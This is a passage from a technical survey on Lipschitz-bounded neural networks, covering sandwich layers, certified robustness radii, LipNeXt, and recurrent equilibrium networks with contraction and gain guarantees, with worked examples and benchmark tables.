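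|Δf|² = 2|w|² − 2|Bᵀw|² ≤ 2√2wᵀBΔx − 2|Bᵀw|² = |Δx|² − |Δx − √2Bᵀw|².

This is at most |Δx|². The entries of Ψ act as LipSDP's multipliers, so training searches over the multipliers and the weights together.

When sandwich layers follow one another, each layer's output matrix merges with the next layer's input matrix. The result is an ordinary feedforward network with weights

Wₖ = 2Ψₖ⁻¹BₖAₖ₋₁ᵀΨₖ₋₁

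between hidden layers. Nothing forces these matrices to have norm at most 1. In the earlier example relu(x+1) − relu(x), the norm product is 2 although the Lipschitz constant is 1, and no rescaling of the neurons reduces it. A network of norm-bounded layers could therefore use these weights only after halving the function. The sandwich form reproduces it exactly. Take Ψ = I, let A have rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), and let B be the column (1/√2, 1/√2). The rows of [A B] have length 1 and are perpendicular. The first weight matrix is √2B, the column (1, 1). If the final linear layer is the row (1/√2, −1/√2), which has norm 1, it combines with √2Aᵀ to give (1, −1).

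The completeness theorem of Wang and Manchester generalizes this example. A feedforward network satisfies the LipSDP condition for a bound γ if and only if its weights have a sandwich form. In the proof of the forward construction, the large LipSDP matrix equals a product PPᵀ, the same device that made stable linear models easy to parameterize. The Cayley transform makes the required blocks diagonal.

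However, sandwich layers are complete only relative to LipSDP. With a bound of 1, they exclude the weights of relu(x) − relu(−x), because LipSDP cannot certify a bound below 2 for those weights, even though the function is 1-Lipschitz.

### Choosing γ, and two extensions

A controller often needs a bound other than 1. If g is a 1-Lipschitz network, then

π(x) = √γ g(√γ x)

has Lipschitz bound γ, because each scaling contributes a factor of √γ. For γ = 4, the network doubles its input and its output. With sandwich layers, this scaling reaches every network that satisfies the LipSDP condition for γ. Scaled residual layers leave some out: Wang and Manchester give a two-neuron example with a certified bound of 1.001 that no scaled SLL layer reproduces.

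*Equilibrium networks* allow neurons to depend on one another in loops. Their hidden vector z is the solution of an equation,

z = φ(Wz + Ux + b), with output y = Yz + c.

A feedforward network is the special case in which W connects each layer only to the next. With a single neuron, z = relu(wz + x) has exactly one solution for every x as long as w is below 1. The steepest slope of z is 1/(1 − w), which is 2 for w = 0.5, because the loop amplifies the input, and 0.5 for w = −1. The LipSDP condition extends to a full matrix W, and in the example with w = 0.5 it gives the exact value, 2. According to Wang and Manchester, the first direct parameterization of this condition, in 2020, was for equilibrium networks, but it did not scale to large deep networks. Running an equilibrium network also takes more computation than running a feedforward one, because the computer must solve the equation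 for every input.

*Bi-Lipschitz networks* add a lower bound to the upper one:

μ|a − b| ≤ |f(a) − f(b)| ≤ γ|a − b|, with μ above 0.

The lower bound μ guarantees that different inputs give different outputs, whereas a Lipschitz bound alone permits a constant function, which loses all information about its input. A simple construction is f(x) = x + g(x), where g has a Lipschitz bound c below 1. This gives μ = 1 − c and a Lipschitz bound γ = 1 + c for f. Repeating x ← y − g(x) until it converges recovers x from y = f(x), and each repetition multiplies the error by at most c. Such a network can serve as a learned change of coordinates.

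### Why ReLU wastes slope under a norm constraint

A ReLU network with one input, one output, and weight matrices of norm at most 1 cannot represent |x|, whose slopes are 1 and −1. The network's slope at a point can have size 1 only if no layer shrinks the signal there, so every neuron that receives part of the signal must be active. If this is true at two points, the same neurons carry the signal at both, and the two slopes are equal. Writing |x| as relu(x) + relu(−x) needs weight matrices whose norms multiply to 2, so under the constraint this form yields only |x|/2.

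Sorting activations avoid the loss. *GroupSort* divides the neurons into groups and sorts the values in each. With groups of two, it replaces each pair of values with their maximum and minimum. Sorting only rearranges the values, so it preserves their norm. For example, a network can compute |x| using weights of norm 1 in both layers. The first layer computes (x, −x)/√2, sorting gives (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and the final weights (1, −1)/√2 return |x|.

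The waste comes from combining ReLU with separate norm constraints, so ReLU does not cause it in every architecture. The one-neuron residual layer described earlier computes −|x|. LipSDP also certifies a bound of 1 for relu(x) + relu(−x), which equals |x|, because with both multipliers set to 1 its quadratic form is (Δx − Δz₁ + Δz₂)², which is never negative. By the completeness theorem, sandwich layers can therefore represent |x| too.

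According to Brau and colleagues, theorists have proved that norm-constrained GroupSort networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded region, but the proof uses a different norm for the weights, and extending it to Euclidean distance is not straightforward. A 2025 result shows that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can also approximate any such function. These theorems cover functions with a single output. Brau and colleagues know of none for several outputs, so it remains open whether the constraint excludes useful 1-Lipschitz policies for driving several motors.

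### From a margin to a certified radius

Most large-scale tests of these layers use image classifiers. A classifier computes a score Fᵢ for each class and picks the class with the highest score. Its *margin* M at an input is the gap between the highest and the second-highest score. If F has Lipschitz bound L, the difference between any two scores has Lipschitz bound √2L, because Fᵢ − Fⱼ is the product of F with a vector that contains a single 1 and a single −1 and so has length √2. Moving the input by a distance r therefore reduces the gap by at most √2Lr, and the predicted class cannot change within the radius

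r = M/(√2L).

Computing the radius takes only one evaluation of the network. For L = 1, a margin of 0.2 gives a radius of 0.141, just enough for the standard test radius of 36/255. In an image with pixel values from 0 to 1, a change of this size could alter one colour value by 36 of its 255 brightness levels or, spread evenly, alter all 3,072 values of an image from CIFAR-10, a common set of small photographs, by less than one level each.

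A large margin is little evidence of robustness if L is unknown. Brau and colleagues plot an ordinary image network whose margin of 10.2 falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, while a 1-Lipschitz network certifies a radius of about 0.24 around the same image. A 1-Lipschitz network with tiny margins still has valid certificates, but their radii are too small to be useful. Training therefore has to reward large margins explicitly, for example with a loss that penalizes the amount by which M falls short of √2Lε, where ε is the desired radius.

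A certified prediction can still be wrong, because the certificate guarantees only that the prediction is stable. Researchers therefore report *certified robust accuracy*, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius.

### Tightness and accuracy in experiments

In 2023, Wang and Manchester compared four layer types in two experiments. They first fitted networks with eight hidden layers to a square wave, whose jumps push a network toward the steepest slope its bound allows, and measured each network's tightness ratio. They then trained classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The table gives the accuracy of the largest model of each type on unaltered images.

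| Layer | Tightness, bound 1 | Tightness, bound 10 | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Parameters | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 77.2% | 47.9% | 31.6% | 48 million | 73 |
| Orthogonal | 74.1% | 64.5% | 52.2% | 48 million | 55 |
| Residual (SLL) | 99.9% | 67.9% | 54.8% | 118 million | 121 |
| Sandwich | 99.9% | 94.0% | 57.5% | 48 million | 78 |

The bounds on the AOL and orthogonal networks were loose because of how their layers combined. With the bound set to 1, each layer measured alone reached at least 99 per cent of its bound, but the complete networks reached only about three quarters of theirs. In the sandwich network, the product of the weight matrices' norms was 65.9, while the certified bound was still 1. Layer type mattered more than model size. A sandwich network with 3 million parameters scored 54.2 per cent on CIFAR-100, close to the 54.8 per cent of an SLL network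 with 118 million.

More recent results suggest that training data can matter more than the choice among several of these layers. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reproduces a 2025 comparison of seven constructions trained with additional generated images. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 ranged only from 76.4 to 78.3 per cent, with Cayley layers at 77.7 and SLL at 76.8. The comparison did not include sandwich or AOL layers. Brau and colleagues cite a separate 2025 measurement in which doubling the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5 per cent to certified accuracy.

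### Scaling to billions of parameters

Earlier certified classifiers were small by current standards, partly because formulas such as the Cayley transform require a lot of computation in wide layers. LipNeXt starts with orthogonal weights and updates them directly within the set of orthogonal matrices, so it needs no free matrix V. Each training step multiplies the weight matrix X by exp(Δ), which is orthogonal because Δᵀ = −Δ. Since Δ is small, the first few terms of the exponential's series are usually enough, and each update adds at most five matrix multiplications. Truncating the series introduces small errors, so training replaces X with the nearest orthogonal matrix at the end of every epoch.

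LipNeXt also avoids convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution that wraps around at the image's edges preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign, so their network shifts some channels by one position in each direction and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Its activation takes the absolute value of some entries and leaves the rest unchanged. When the activation changes half the entries this way and sits between orthogonal matrices, it is equivalent to sorting pairs.

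The table lists the results of the largest model on each data set. Only the CIFAR models used additional generated images.

| Data set | Parameters | Accuracy without perturbation | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 512 million | 63.6% | 55.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 18.0% |
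| ImageNet | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | not reported |

On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the 2023 sandwich network had certified 24.7 per cent of images at 36/255. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, LipNeXt's gain depends on the radius. At a radius of 1, a separately trained LipNeXt model certified 22.4 per cent, against 14.2 per cent for the earlier LiResNet. At 36/255, LipNeXt led the best earlier model, BRONet, by only half a percentage point. BRONet, which has 86 million parameters but did use generated images, certified 40.7 per cent with them and 37.6 per cent without.

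Width helped more than depth. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, increasing the width from 1,024 to 4,096 raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9 to 30.0 per cent. Doubling the depth from 64 to 128 layers barely changed that accuracy.

None of these models uses attention, the core operation of transformers, because standard attention has no Lipschitz bound. It multiplies functions of the input together, so its slope can grow without limit as the input grows. Lipschitz variants exist, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional models.

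LipNeXt also trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with about three significant digits. Brau and colleagues warn that its Lipschitz bound then depends on the arithmetic of the whole computation. A network with 32 blocks multiplies by 96 orthogonal matrices, and if small errors gave each a norm of 1.001, the bound would rise from 1 to about 1.10. A formally verified certifier exposed a failure of this general kind in the reference code of an earlier method, GloRo. In one demonstration, the flawed code certified 98.42 per cent of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded.

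*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) presents a certifier that accounts for rounding in the deployed network. The stricter test reduced certified accuracy only slightly, except on the CIFAR-10 models, where measurements taken before deployment recovered most of the loss.

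## Recurrent equilibrium networks: stable memory with a chosen gain

The output of the layers described so far depends only on the current input, but a policy often needs earlier inputs too. If the pendulum's only sensor measures the rod's angle, for example, the policy has to infer the angular velocity from successive measurements. The recurrent equilibrium network (REN), which Revay and colleagues introduced in 2021, gives an equilibrium network memory by adding a state. Its construction guarantees contraction and, if the designer wants it, a chosen incremental gain.

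### The equations

At each time step, a REN with n states and q neurons computes

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + B₁w(t) + B₂u(t) + bₓ

v(t) = C₁x(t) + D₁₁w(t) + D₁₂u(t) + bᵥ

w(t) = φ(v(t))

y(t) = C₂x(t) + D₂₁w(t) + D₂₂u(t) + b_y.

Here u and y are the network's own input and output. When the REN is the policy, u holds the plant's measurements and y holds the control inputs. Without w, the equations describe a linear system with constant offsets. The only nonlinearity is φ, which acts on each neuron separately and, like relu and tanh, has slopes between 0 and 1.

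The matrix D₁₁ connects the neurons to each other within a single time step. The computer already has x(t) and u(t) at that point, so it can add up b = C₁x + D₁₂u + bᵥ, but it still has to find w from

w = φ(D₁₁w + b).

This is the *implicit layer*, whose equation may have no solution or several. For one relu neuron with D₁₁ = 2, both w = 0 and w = 1 solve the equation when b = −1, and no w solves it when b = 1. The survey *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) lists solvability as a key challenge for such networks.

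### Solving the implicit layer

The layer has exactly one solution for every b if there is a diagonal matrix Λ with positive entries such that

2Λ − ΛD₁₁ − D₁₁ᵀΛ

is positive definite. For one neuron, this just means D₁₁ < 1. Manchester and colleagues give a short proof that there cannot be two solutions. Suppose there were, and let Δw be their difference. Their inputs to φ would differ by D₁₁Δw, so the slope conditions, weighted by Λ, would give ΔwᵀΛ(D₁₁Δw − Δw) ≥ 0. But positive definiteness makes the same expression negative unless Δw = 0. A separate contraction argument shows that a solution exists.

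One way to find w is to insert a guess on the right, move the guess part of the way towards the result, and repeat. With one relu neuron, D₁₁ = −3 and b = 4, the solution is w = 1. Starting from 0 and moving a fifth of the way each time gives 0.8, 0.96, 0.992 and so on, converging to 1. Moving all the way each time makes the guess alternate between 4 and 0 forever. Revay and colleagues used the Peaceman–Rachford splitting algorithm, a faster relative of this damped iteration.

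Training also needs the derivative of the solution. Differentiating both sides of the layer's equation gives

∂w/∂b = (I − JD₁₁)⁻¹J,

where J is the diagonal matrix of the activations' slopes at the solution. The condition on Λ guarantees that the inverse exists. For one active relu neuron with D₁₁ = 0.5, the derivative is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, the amplification found earlier for an equilibrium network with the same loop. The formula uses only the solution itself, so the software does not have to trace back through the solver's steps.

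In practice, the solver stops early and returns some ŵ that leaves a residual r = ŵ − φ(D₁₁ŵ + b). A small residual does not always mean a small error. Let m be the smallest eigenvalue of 2Λ − ΛD₁₁ − D₁₁ᵀΛ. The difference d = (ŵ − r) − w is a difference between two outputs of φ, so the slope conditions apply to it and give m|d|² ≤ 2‖ΛD₁₁‖|d||r|. It follows that

|ŵ − w| ≤ (1 + 2‖ΛD₁₁‖/m)|r|.

For one neuron with D₁₁ = 0.5, the error can be twice the residual. With D₁₁ = 0.99, it can be 100 times the residual, because the layer is close to having no unique solution.

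The solver's error, like rounding error, acts as a small persistent disturbance, displacing the state by B₁(ŵ − w) at each step. Suppose the exact REN shrinks the distance between two runs by a factor α per step, in a suitable measure, and the displacement never exceeds δ in that measure. Two computed runs with the same inputs then approach each other only to within 2δ/(1 − α). For α = 0.7 and δ = 10⁻⁶, that is about 7 × 10⁻⁶, which hardly matters for a motor. The gain bound also needs an allowance, which grows with the length of the run because each step adds its own error to the summed squares. Errors in the derivative can slow training, but they cannot produce an unstable network, because every parameter value yields a contracting REN.

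The *acyclic* REN doesn't need a solver. Its D₁₁ is strictly lower triangular, so each neuron can depend only on the neurons before it. The computer can therefore work through the rows in order, as Shakib (2025) notes in *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation*. There is always exactly one solution, and it is computed exactly apart from rounding errors. *Youla-REN* (2021) uses the acyclic version by default, on the grounds that it often gives models of similar quality to the full REN.

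### When is a REN contracting?

A solvable layer does not make the memory stable. For that, compare two runs with the same inputs. Their differences obey

Δx₊ = AΔx + B₁Δw, Δv = C₁Δx + D₁₁Δw,

where Δx₊ is the difference in state one step later. Measure the squared distance between the runs by V = ΔxᵀPΔx for some positive definite matrix P. Now require that

ΔxᵀPΔx − Δx₊ᵀPΔx₊ > 2ΔwᵀΛ(Δv − Δw)

for all Δx and Δw that are not both zero. For differences that come from the network, the slope conditions make the right side at least 0, so V decreases at every step. Because the inequality is strict and both sides are quadratic, V shrinks by at least a fixed factor each time, and the REN is contracting.

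Collecting terms turns the requirement into a condition on a matrix. Start from the block matrix with rows

(P, −C₁ᵀΛ) and (−ΛC₁, 2Λ − ΛD₁₁ − D₁₁ᵀΛ),

and subtract [A B₁]ᵀP[A B₁]. The result has to be positive definite. Its lower right block can satisfy this only if 2Λ − ΛD₁₁ − D₁₁ᵀΛ is itself positive definite, so a REN that passes the test always has a uniquely solvable layer.

The same test can certify a particular rate of contraction. If it passes when α²P replaces the P in the upper left corner, as Shakib does, the distance √V shrinks by at least a factor of α per step. The square matters because with αP, V shrinks by at least a factor of α, but the distance is only guaranteed to shrink by a factor of √α.

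Like LipSDP's condition, this one is sufficient but not necessary. It also must hold with the same P everywhere in the state space. Other methods let P vary with the state, which admits more networks but makes the condition harder to enforce.

### Removing the constraint

For a given network, P and Λ are the only unknowns and the condition is an LMI. During training, A, B₁, C₁ and D₁₁ are also unknown, so the condition contains products of unknowns, such as AᵀPA and ΛC₁, and is no longer linear. The set of permitted networks is not convex, because when B₁ and C₁ are zero, the permitted matrices A are exactly the stable ones, which do not form a convex set.

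Two substitutions make the condition linear. The first treats the products Ĉ₁ = ΛC₁ and D̂₁₁ = ΛD₁₁ as the unknowns. Since Λ is invertible, C₁ and D₁₁ can be recovered afterwards. The second multiplies the state equation by an invertible matrix E, as for linear models:

Ex(t+1) = Fx(t) + B̂₁w(t) + B̂₂u(t) + b̂,

so that A = E⁻¹F and B₁ = E⁻¹B̂₁. Choose the distance matrix as P = EᵀR⁻¹E, where R is positive definite. The subtracted term then becomes [F B̂₁]ᵀR⁻¹[F B̂₁], in which E no longer appears. Only the P in the upper left corner is still nonlinear, and it has a linear lower bound,

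EᵀR⁻¹E ≥ E + Eᵀ − R,

because the difference between the two sides is (E − R)ᵀR⁻¹(E − R), which is never negative. It is therefore enough that the matrix with rows

(E + Eᵀ − R, −Ĉ₁ᵀ, Fᵀ)

(−Ĉ₁, 2Λ − D̂₁₁ − D̂₁₁ᵀ, B̂₁ᵀ)

(F, B̂₁, R)

is positive definite. The last row and column replace the term with R⁻¹, by a standard rule for block matrices called the Schur complement. Every entry is linear in the unknowns, so this is an LMI. Using the lower bound excludes no networks either. If a REN satisfies the original condition with some P, then E = R = P satisfies the LMI.

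Call this matrix H. Instead of searching for weights that make H positive definite, training adjusts an arbitrary square matrix X with 2n + q rows, computes

H = XᵀX + εI

with a small positive ε, and reads the weights from its blocks:

R = H₃₃, F = H₃₁, B̂₁ = H₃₂, Ĉ₁ = −H₂₁, E = (H₁₁ + H₃₃)/2.

Training can also add any skew-symmetric matrix to E, because it cancels in E + Eᵀ. In the acyclic version, Λ is half the diagonal of H₂₂, and D̂₁₁ is the negative of the part of H₂₂ below the diagonal. In the full version, Λ is a free positive diagonal matrix, and D̂₁₁ is Λ − H₂₂/2 plus any skew-symmetric matrix. The remaining weights, B₂, C₂, D₁₂, D₂₁ and D₂₂, and all the biases are free, because contraction is defined by comparing runs that receive the same inputs.

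The implicit layer makes this construction easy. An earlier model from the same group, the robust RNN, had no D₁₁, so the middle block of its LMI was 2Λ, which is diagonal. The middle block of XᵀX is generally not diagonal. Manchester and colleagues point out that with D₁₁, the LMI's middle block can be any positive definite matrix, so every X gives a valid network.

*Learning Over Contracting and Lipschitz Closed-Loops for Partially-Observed Nonlinear Systems (Extended Version)* (2023) compares this approach with the alternatives. Rescaling the weights until their norms are small enough is simple but more conservative. Solving a large semidefinite program during training, or projecting the weights back onto the permitted set, is significantly slower.

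### One state and one neuron

The smallest acyclic REN has n = q = 1, so H is a 3 × 3 matrix. Suppose training has arrived at an X for which H has rows

(2, −0.6, 0.8), (−0.6, 2, 0.4) and (0.8, 0.4, 1).

The rows and columns belong to the state, the neuron and the state again. H is positive definite, with leading determinants 2, 3.64 and 1.656. Reading off the blocks gives R = 1, F = 0.8, B̂₁ = 0.4 and Ĉ₁ = 0.6. E is (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5, and Λ is half of H₂₂, or 1. A single neuron has no earlier neuron to depend on, so D₁₁ = 0. Dividing by E and Λ gives

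A = 0.8/1.5 ≈ 0.533, B₁ = 0.4/1.5 ≈ 0.267, C₁ = 0.6.

With zero biases and no input, the network is x(t+1) = 0.533x(t) + 0.267φ(0.6x(t)). The slope of this map is 0.533 + 0.16s, where s is the slope of the activation φ. Since s lies between 0 and 1, the map's slope lies between 0.533 and 0.693. The gap between any two runs therefore shrinks by at least 30.7 per cent per step. Inputs and biases shift the point at which the neuron switches on but do not change the range of slopes.

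The certificate that comes with H is almost as good. Here P = E²/R = 2.25, and with α²P in the upper left corner, the contraction condition holds for every α above about 0.699. A better choice of Λ would lower this bound to the true value of 0.693.

A designer who wants faster forgetting can prescribe α without changing X by computing E = (H₁₁ + H₃₃/α²)/2 instead. For the same H and α = 0.5, E becomes 3 and the slopes lie between 0.267 and 0.347, below the prescribed 0.5.

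### Prescribing a gain or passivity

A contracting REN can still be very sensitive to its input, because B₂ and C₂ may be as large as training makes them. To bound the incremental gain by γ, require that

V(t+1) − V(t) ≤ γ|Δu(t)|² − |Δy(t)|²/γ

for any two runs. Summing over time and multiplying by γ gives ‖Δy‖² ≤ γ²‖Δu‖² + γV(0), which is the gain bound with an allowance for different starting states.

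The slope conditions and the matrix E enter as before. In the simplest version, D₂₂ = 0, and the whole change to the construction is a correction to H. Write D̂₁₂ = ΛD₁₂, and form two block columns, a with entries (C₂ᵀ, D₂₁ᵀ, 0) and b with entries (0, −D̂₁₂, B̂₂). Before reading off the state and neuron weights, replace H by

H + (aaᵀ + bbᵀ)/γ.

The blocks of a contain the weights through which the state and neurons affect the output, and b contains the weights through which the input enters. Training can still set all of these weights freely. If training makes them larger, the correction grows and changes the other weights enough to keep the gain below γ.

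In the one-neuron example, let y = x, B̂₂ = 1 and D₁₂ = 0. The correction then adds 1/γ to both H₁₁ and H₃₃. For γ = 1, E rises to 2.5, the steepest slope of the state map falls to 0.416, and B₂ is 0.4. With a relu neuron that stays active, the gain is 0.4/(1 − 0.416) ≈ 0.68. For γ = 0.1, E is 11.5, the steepest slope is 0.09, and the gain is about 0.096. A tighter bound reduces both the input weight and the memory, at least when the rest of H does not change to compensate.

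If D₂₂ is not zero, part of each input change reaches the output immediately, so the spectral norm of D₂₂ must be below γ. Revay and colleagues guarantee this with a Cayley transform, which is also used to build orthogonal layers.

Changing the quadratic function on the right side of the inequality gives passivity and other incremental IQCs. For passivity, the function is the product of Δu and Δy, up to a constant factor. A passive REN needs D₂₂, and the scalar system x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + 0.1u(t) with y = x again shows why. If the input difference alternates between 1 and −1, the output difference settles into alternating between −0.056 and 0.056. Because the state responds one step late, the output difference then always has the opposite sign to the current input difference, so the system is not passive. Adding 0.06u(t) to the output makes it passive. In a passive REN, D₂₂ + D₂₂ᵀ has to be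 positive definite, which training can again ensure with a matrix of the form MᵀM + εI.

Revay and colleagues also prove that a contracting REN always has some finite gain bound, even if nobody prescribed one. As γ grows, the correction divided by γ shrinks until it fits within the margin by which H is positive definite. But the bound may be too large to be useful.

### What RENs can represent

Many familiar models are RENs with some of the weights set to zero:

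- Without neurons, a REN is a linear system, and the LMI admits every stable one.
- Without a state, it is an equilibrium network. This includes feedforward networks of any depth, which are also acyclic.
- With D₁₁ = 0, it is the robust RNN, which in turn contains the sets of contracting recurrent networks that researchers had published before it.
- With B₁ = 0 and C₂ = 0, it is a Wiener model, a linear system whose state passes through a static nonlinearity. With B₂ = 0 and C₁ = 0, it is a Hammerstein model, in which the nonlinearity comes first. Engineers often use both to describe a sensor or actuator that distorts a signal.
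- If the state simply stores the last few inputs, the output is a nonlinear function of a finite window of the past.

Wang, Barbara and colleagues (2021), in *Learning over All Stabilizing Nonlinear Controllers for a Partially-Observed Linear System*, use the last case to prove a more general result, that RENs are universal approximators of contracting and Lipschitz systems. For any such system, any limit on the size of the inputs and any tolerance, some REN's output stays within that tolerance of the system's output at all times. The proof first shows that the influence of old inputs decays exponentially. A long enough window of recent inputs therefore determines the output almost completely, and a large enough static network can compute it from that window.

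The theorem gives no bound on how many states and neurons this takes. It also doesn't guarantee that the approximating REN satisfies the same gain bound as the original system, so it doesn't determine how much accuracy is lost by prescribing γ. It does show that using a single P for the whole state space is less restrictive than it looks, since a larger REN can compensate for the restriction.

A contracting REN cannot store information forever. Under the same inputs, all its runs converge, so it cannot store the position of a switch that somebody pressed an hour ago. It also cannot be an exact integrator, x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), which many industrial controllers use to remove a lasting offset, because an integrator keeps any initial difference between runs unchanged. A designer who needs either behaviour must add it outside the REN and prove its stability separately.

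More recent papers extend the construction. *Robustly Invertible Nonlinear Dynamics and the BiLipREN* (2026) parameterizes RENs that are bi-Lipschitz, so their gain has a lower bound as well as an upper one. Each network has an explicit inverse of the same type, which recovers the input sequence from the output. In *Contracting Neural Networks* (2026), Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues derive sharp LMI conditions for two classical recurrent architectures, firing-rate and Hopfield networks. They turn these conditions into an exact parameterization of the weight matrices and use it to build implicit layers, which performed competitively on image classification with fewer parameters.

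*A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) lets the weights of the implicit layer depend on the input. For each input, the weights satisfy the same kind of diagonal condition that makes a REN's layer solvable, so the layer still has exactly one solution. But the layer is only locally Lipschitz, because its slope can grow with the size of the solution, and no single γ holds for all inputs. Input-dependent weights make the layer more expressive but less useful where a controller needs a global bound.

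### Drawing stable models at random, and shrinking them

Since every X gives a contracting REN, filling X with random numbers gives a random stable model. This is useful for building an *echo state network*, a recurrent network with random, fixed internal weights in which training adjusts only the output weights. The output is linear in those weights, so fitting them to data by least squares is a convex problem, with no risk of a poor local minimum. The difficulty has always been ensuring that the random network forgets its starting state. Revay and colleagues solve this by drawing X from a normal distribution and building an acyclic REN from it. In one example, they used such a REN, with 50 states and 500 neurons, as the Youla parameter, which is the trainable part of a stabilizing controller.

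Shakib used a random REN to test a method for making trained networks smaller. The method reuses the matrix P that training produces to certify the REN's contraction rate and gain bound. It restricts the state to the subspace spanned by the columns of a matrix V, projecting the new state back onto that subspace after each step. If the projection is perpendicular in the distance defined by P, it never moves two states further apart. The smaller network therefore keeps the same contraction rate and gain bound for any V, without a new semidefinite program. The choice of V affects only accuracy. An iterative algorithm selects V, but it is not guaranteed to converge.

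His test network had 100 states, 100 neurons and a prescribed gain of 2. When he reduced it to 10 states, its response to random noise differed from the original response by less than a tenth of the response's size. The largest gain he observed was below 2 for the original network and for every reduced size he tried. The method keeps all 100 neurons, so it reduces computation only in the linear part.

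### The F-16 vibration benchmark

Revay and colleagues tested RENs in 2021 on a public data set from a ground vibration test of an F-16 fighter jet. A shaker mounted on a wing excited the aircraft with many frequencies at once, and three accelerometers recorded the structure's response. The task is to predict the accelerations from the excitation, which is hard because the structure resonates strongly and behaves nonlinearly. The data consist of seven experiments with different amplitudes, each 73,728 samples long. Four were for training and three for testing.

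They compared RENs with a plain recurrent network and with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a widely used recurrent design that is relatively easy to train. All the models had about 118,000 trainable parameters, with 340 neurons in the plain network, 170 in the LSTM, and 75 states and 150 neurons in the RENs. The REN's parameterization is redundant, so equal parameter counts do not give it an advantage in size. The full REN's matrices A, B₁, C₁ and D₁₁ together have only 225² = 50,625 entries.

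The error in the table is the norm of the prediction error divided by the norm of the measured response. Revay and colleagues used gradient ascent over pairs of input sequences to find the observed gain, which is a lower bound on the true gain.

| Prescribed gain | Observed gain, acyclic | Error, acyclic | Observed gain, full | Error, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% | 9.1 | 30.3% |
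| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% | 17.1 | 26.8% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% | 36.0 | 21.8% |
| 60 | 44.9 | 18.5% | 44.6 | 19.9% |
| 100 | 60.6 | 17.2% | 57.9 | 19.3% |
| None | 91.0 | 16.2% | 85.3 | 16.8% |

Limiting the gain to 10 nearly doubled the acyclic REN's error compared with no prescribed bound, while a bound of 100 raised it by only one percentage point. Resonance probably explains much of the larger increase, since a resonating structure responds strongly to small inputs at certain frequencies and a model with a low gain cannot reproduce that.

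For bounds up to 40, the observed gain was at least 85 per cent of the bound, so the certificates were fairly tight. For a bound of 100, it was about 60 per cent. That bound still affected training, even though the search had found a gain of only 91 in the acyclic network trained without a bound. The certificate may exclude some networks whose true gain is below 100, as LipSDP does for feedforward networks, or the search may have missed the worst inputs for the unrestricted network.

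The acyclic REN had a slightly lower error than the full one in every row. Revay and colleagues do not consider the difference significant, but the results give no reason to accept the extra computation of an implicit solver. The robust RNN, which has no connections between neurons (D₁₁ = 0) and no prescribed gain, did worse, with an error of 24 per cent against 16 per cent for the acyclic REN.

With a loose bound or none, RENs also had a slightly lower error than the LSTM and reached a slightly lower training loss in a similar number of passes through the data. The difference in sensitivity was larger, with the RENs' observed gain typically about a tenth of the plain recurrent network's. Revay and colleagues also applied small worst-case perturbations to a selection of the trained models, including the LSTM and the plain network. The output changed 8.6 to 980 times as much as the input,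 and they describe both conventional networks as very sensitive.

The second benchmark was an electronic circuit with a Wiener–Hammerstein structure, in which a static nonlinearity sits between two linear systems. The training data contained strong noise that entered inside the circuit, but the test data did not. The models were smaller, with about 42,000 parameters, and the REN had 40 states and 100 neurons. The REN again offered the best combination of accuracy and robustness, with about one per cent of the plain network's sensitivity. The plain network's predictions on the test signal were jagged and erratic, behaviour that a gain bound helps to prevent.

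Both benchmarks measure prediction, with no feedback from the model to the system it describes. They also test the models on the same general kinds of signal used in training. Revay and colleagues standardized the F-16 data first, so a gain of 10 on that benchmark has no direct physical meaning. The same kind of trade-off applies in control, where a designer can choose γ before training and then measure any resulting loss in performance. Since 2021, researchers have looked for models that offer the same choice with less computation per time step.

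## Faster and alternative stable recurrent models

RENs have two practical drawbacks. First, the implicit layer is slow on a graphics processor (GPU), which gets its speed from doing thousands of operations at once. Even the acyclic version, which needs no solver, computes its neurons one after another and leaves most of the chip idle. Second, the existing parameterization doesn't let a designer build in convolutional layers, in which most connections are absent and the rest share a few weights. A designer would want these layers for a policy that takes camera images. A REN can represent them with a suitable D₁₁, but the parameterization produces only full or strictly lower triangular matrices.

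### R2DN: a deep network inside a linear loop

Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2025), in *R2DN*, make two changes to the REN to remove these drawbacks. They set D₁₁ to zero, and they replace the separate activations with a deep feedforward network φ whose Lipschitz bound is 1. The result is the robust recurrent deep network, or R2DN:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + B₁w(t) + B₂u(t) + bₓ

v(t) = C₁x(t) + D₁₂u(t) + bᵥ

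w(t) = φ(v(t))

y(t) = C₂x(t) + D₂₁w(t) + D₂₂u(t) + b_y.

Because v no longer depends on w, the model computes v first, then w, and then the output and next state. The function φ can be any 1-Lipschitz network, including a convolutional one.

To see why the memory is stable, compare two runs with the same inputs and let V = ΔxᵀPΔx. The construction makes the linear part satisfy

V(t+1) − V(t) < |Δw|² − |Δv|²

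whenever the differences are not all zero. Because φ is 1-Lipschitz, |Δw| is at most |Δv|, so V decreases at every step. This is the small-gain theorem applied inside the model, as the inequality also implies that the linear part has a gain below 1 from w to v.

The parameterization is simpler than the REN's. Training adjusts a square matrix X with 2n rows, where n is the number of states, and leaves C₁ and B̂₁ free. It then forms

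H = XᵀX + εI + diag(C₁ᵀC₁, B̂₁B̂₁ᵀ)

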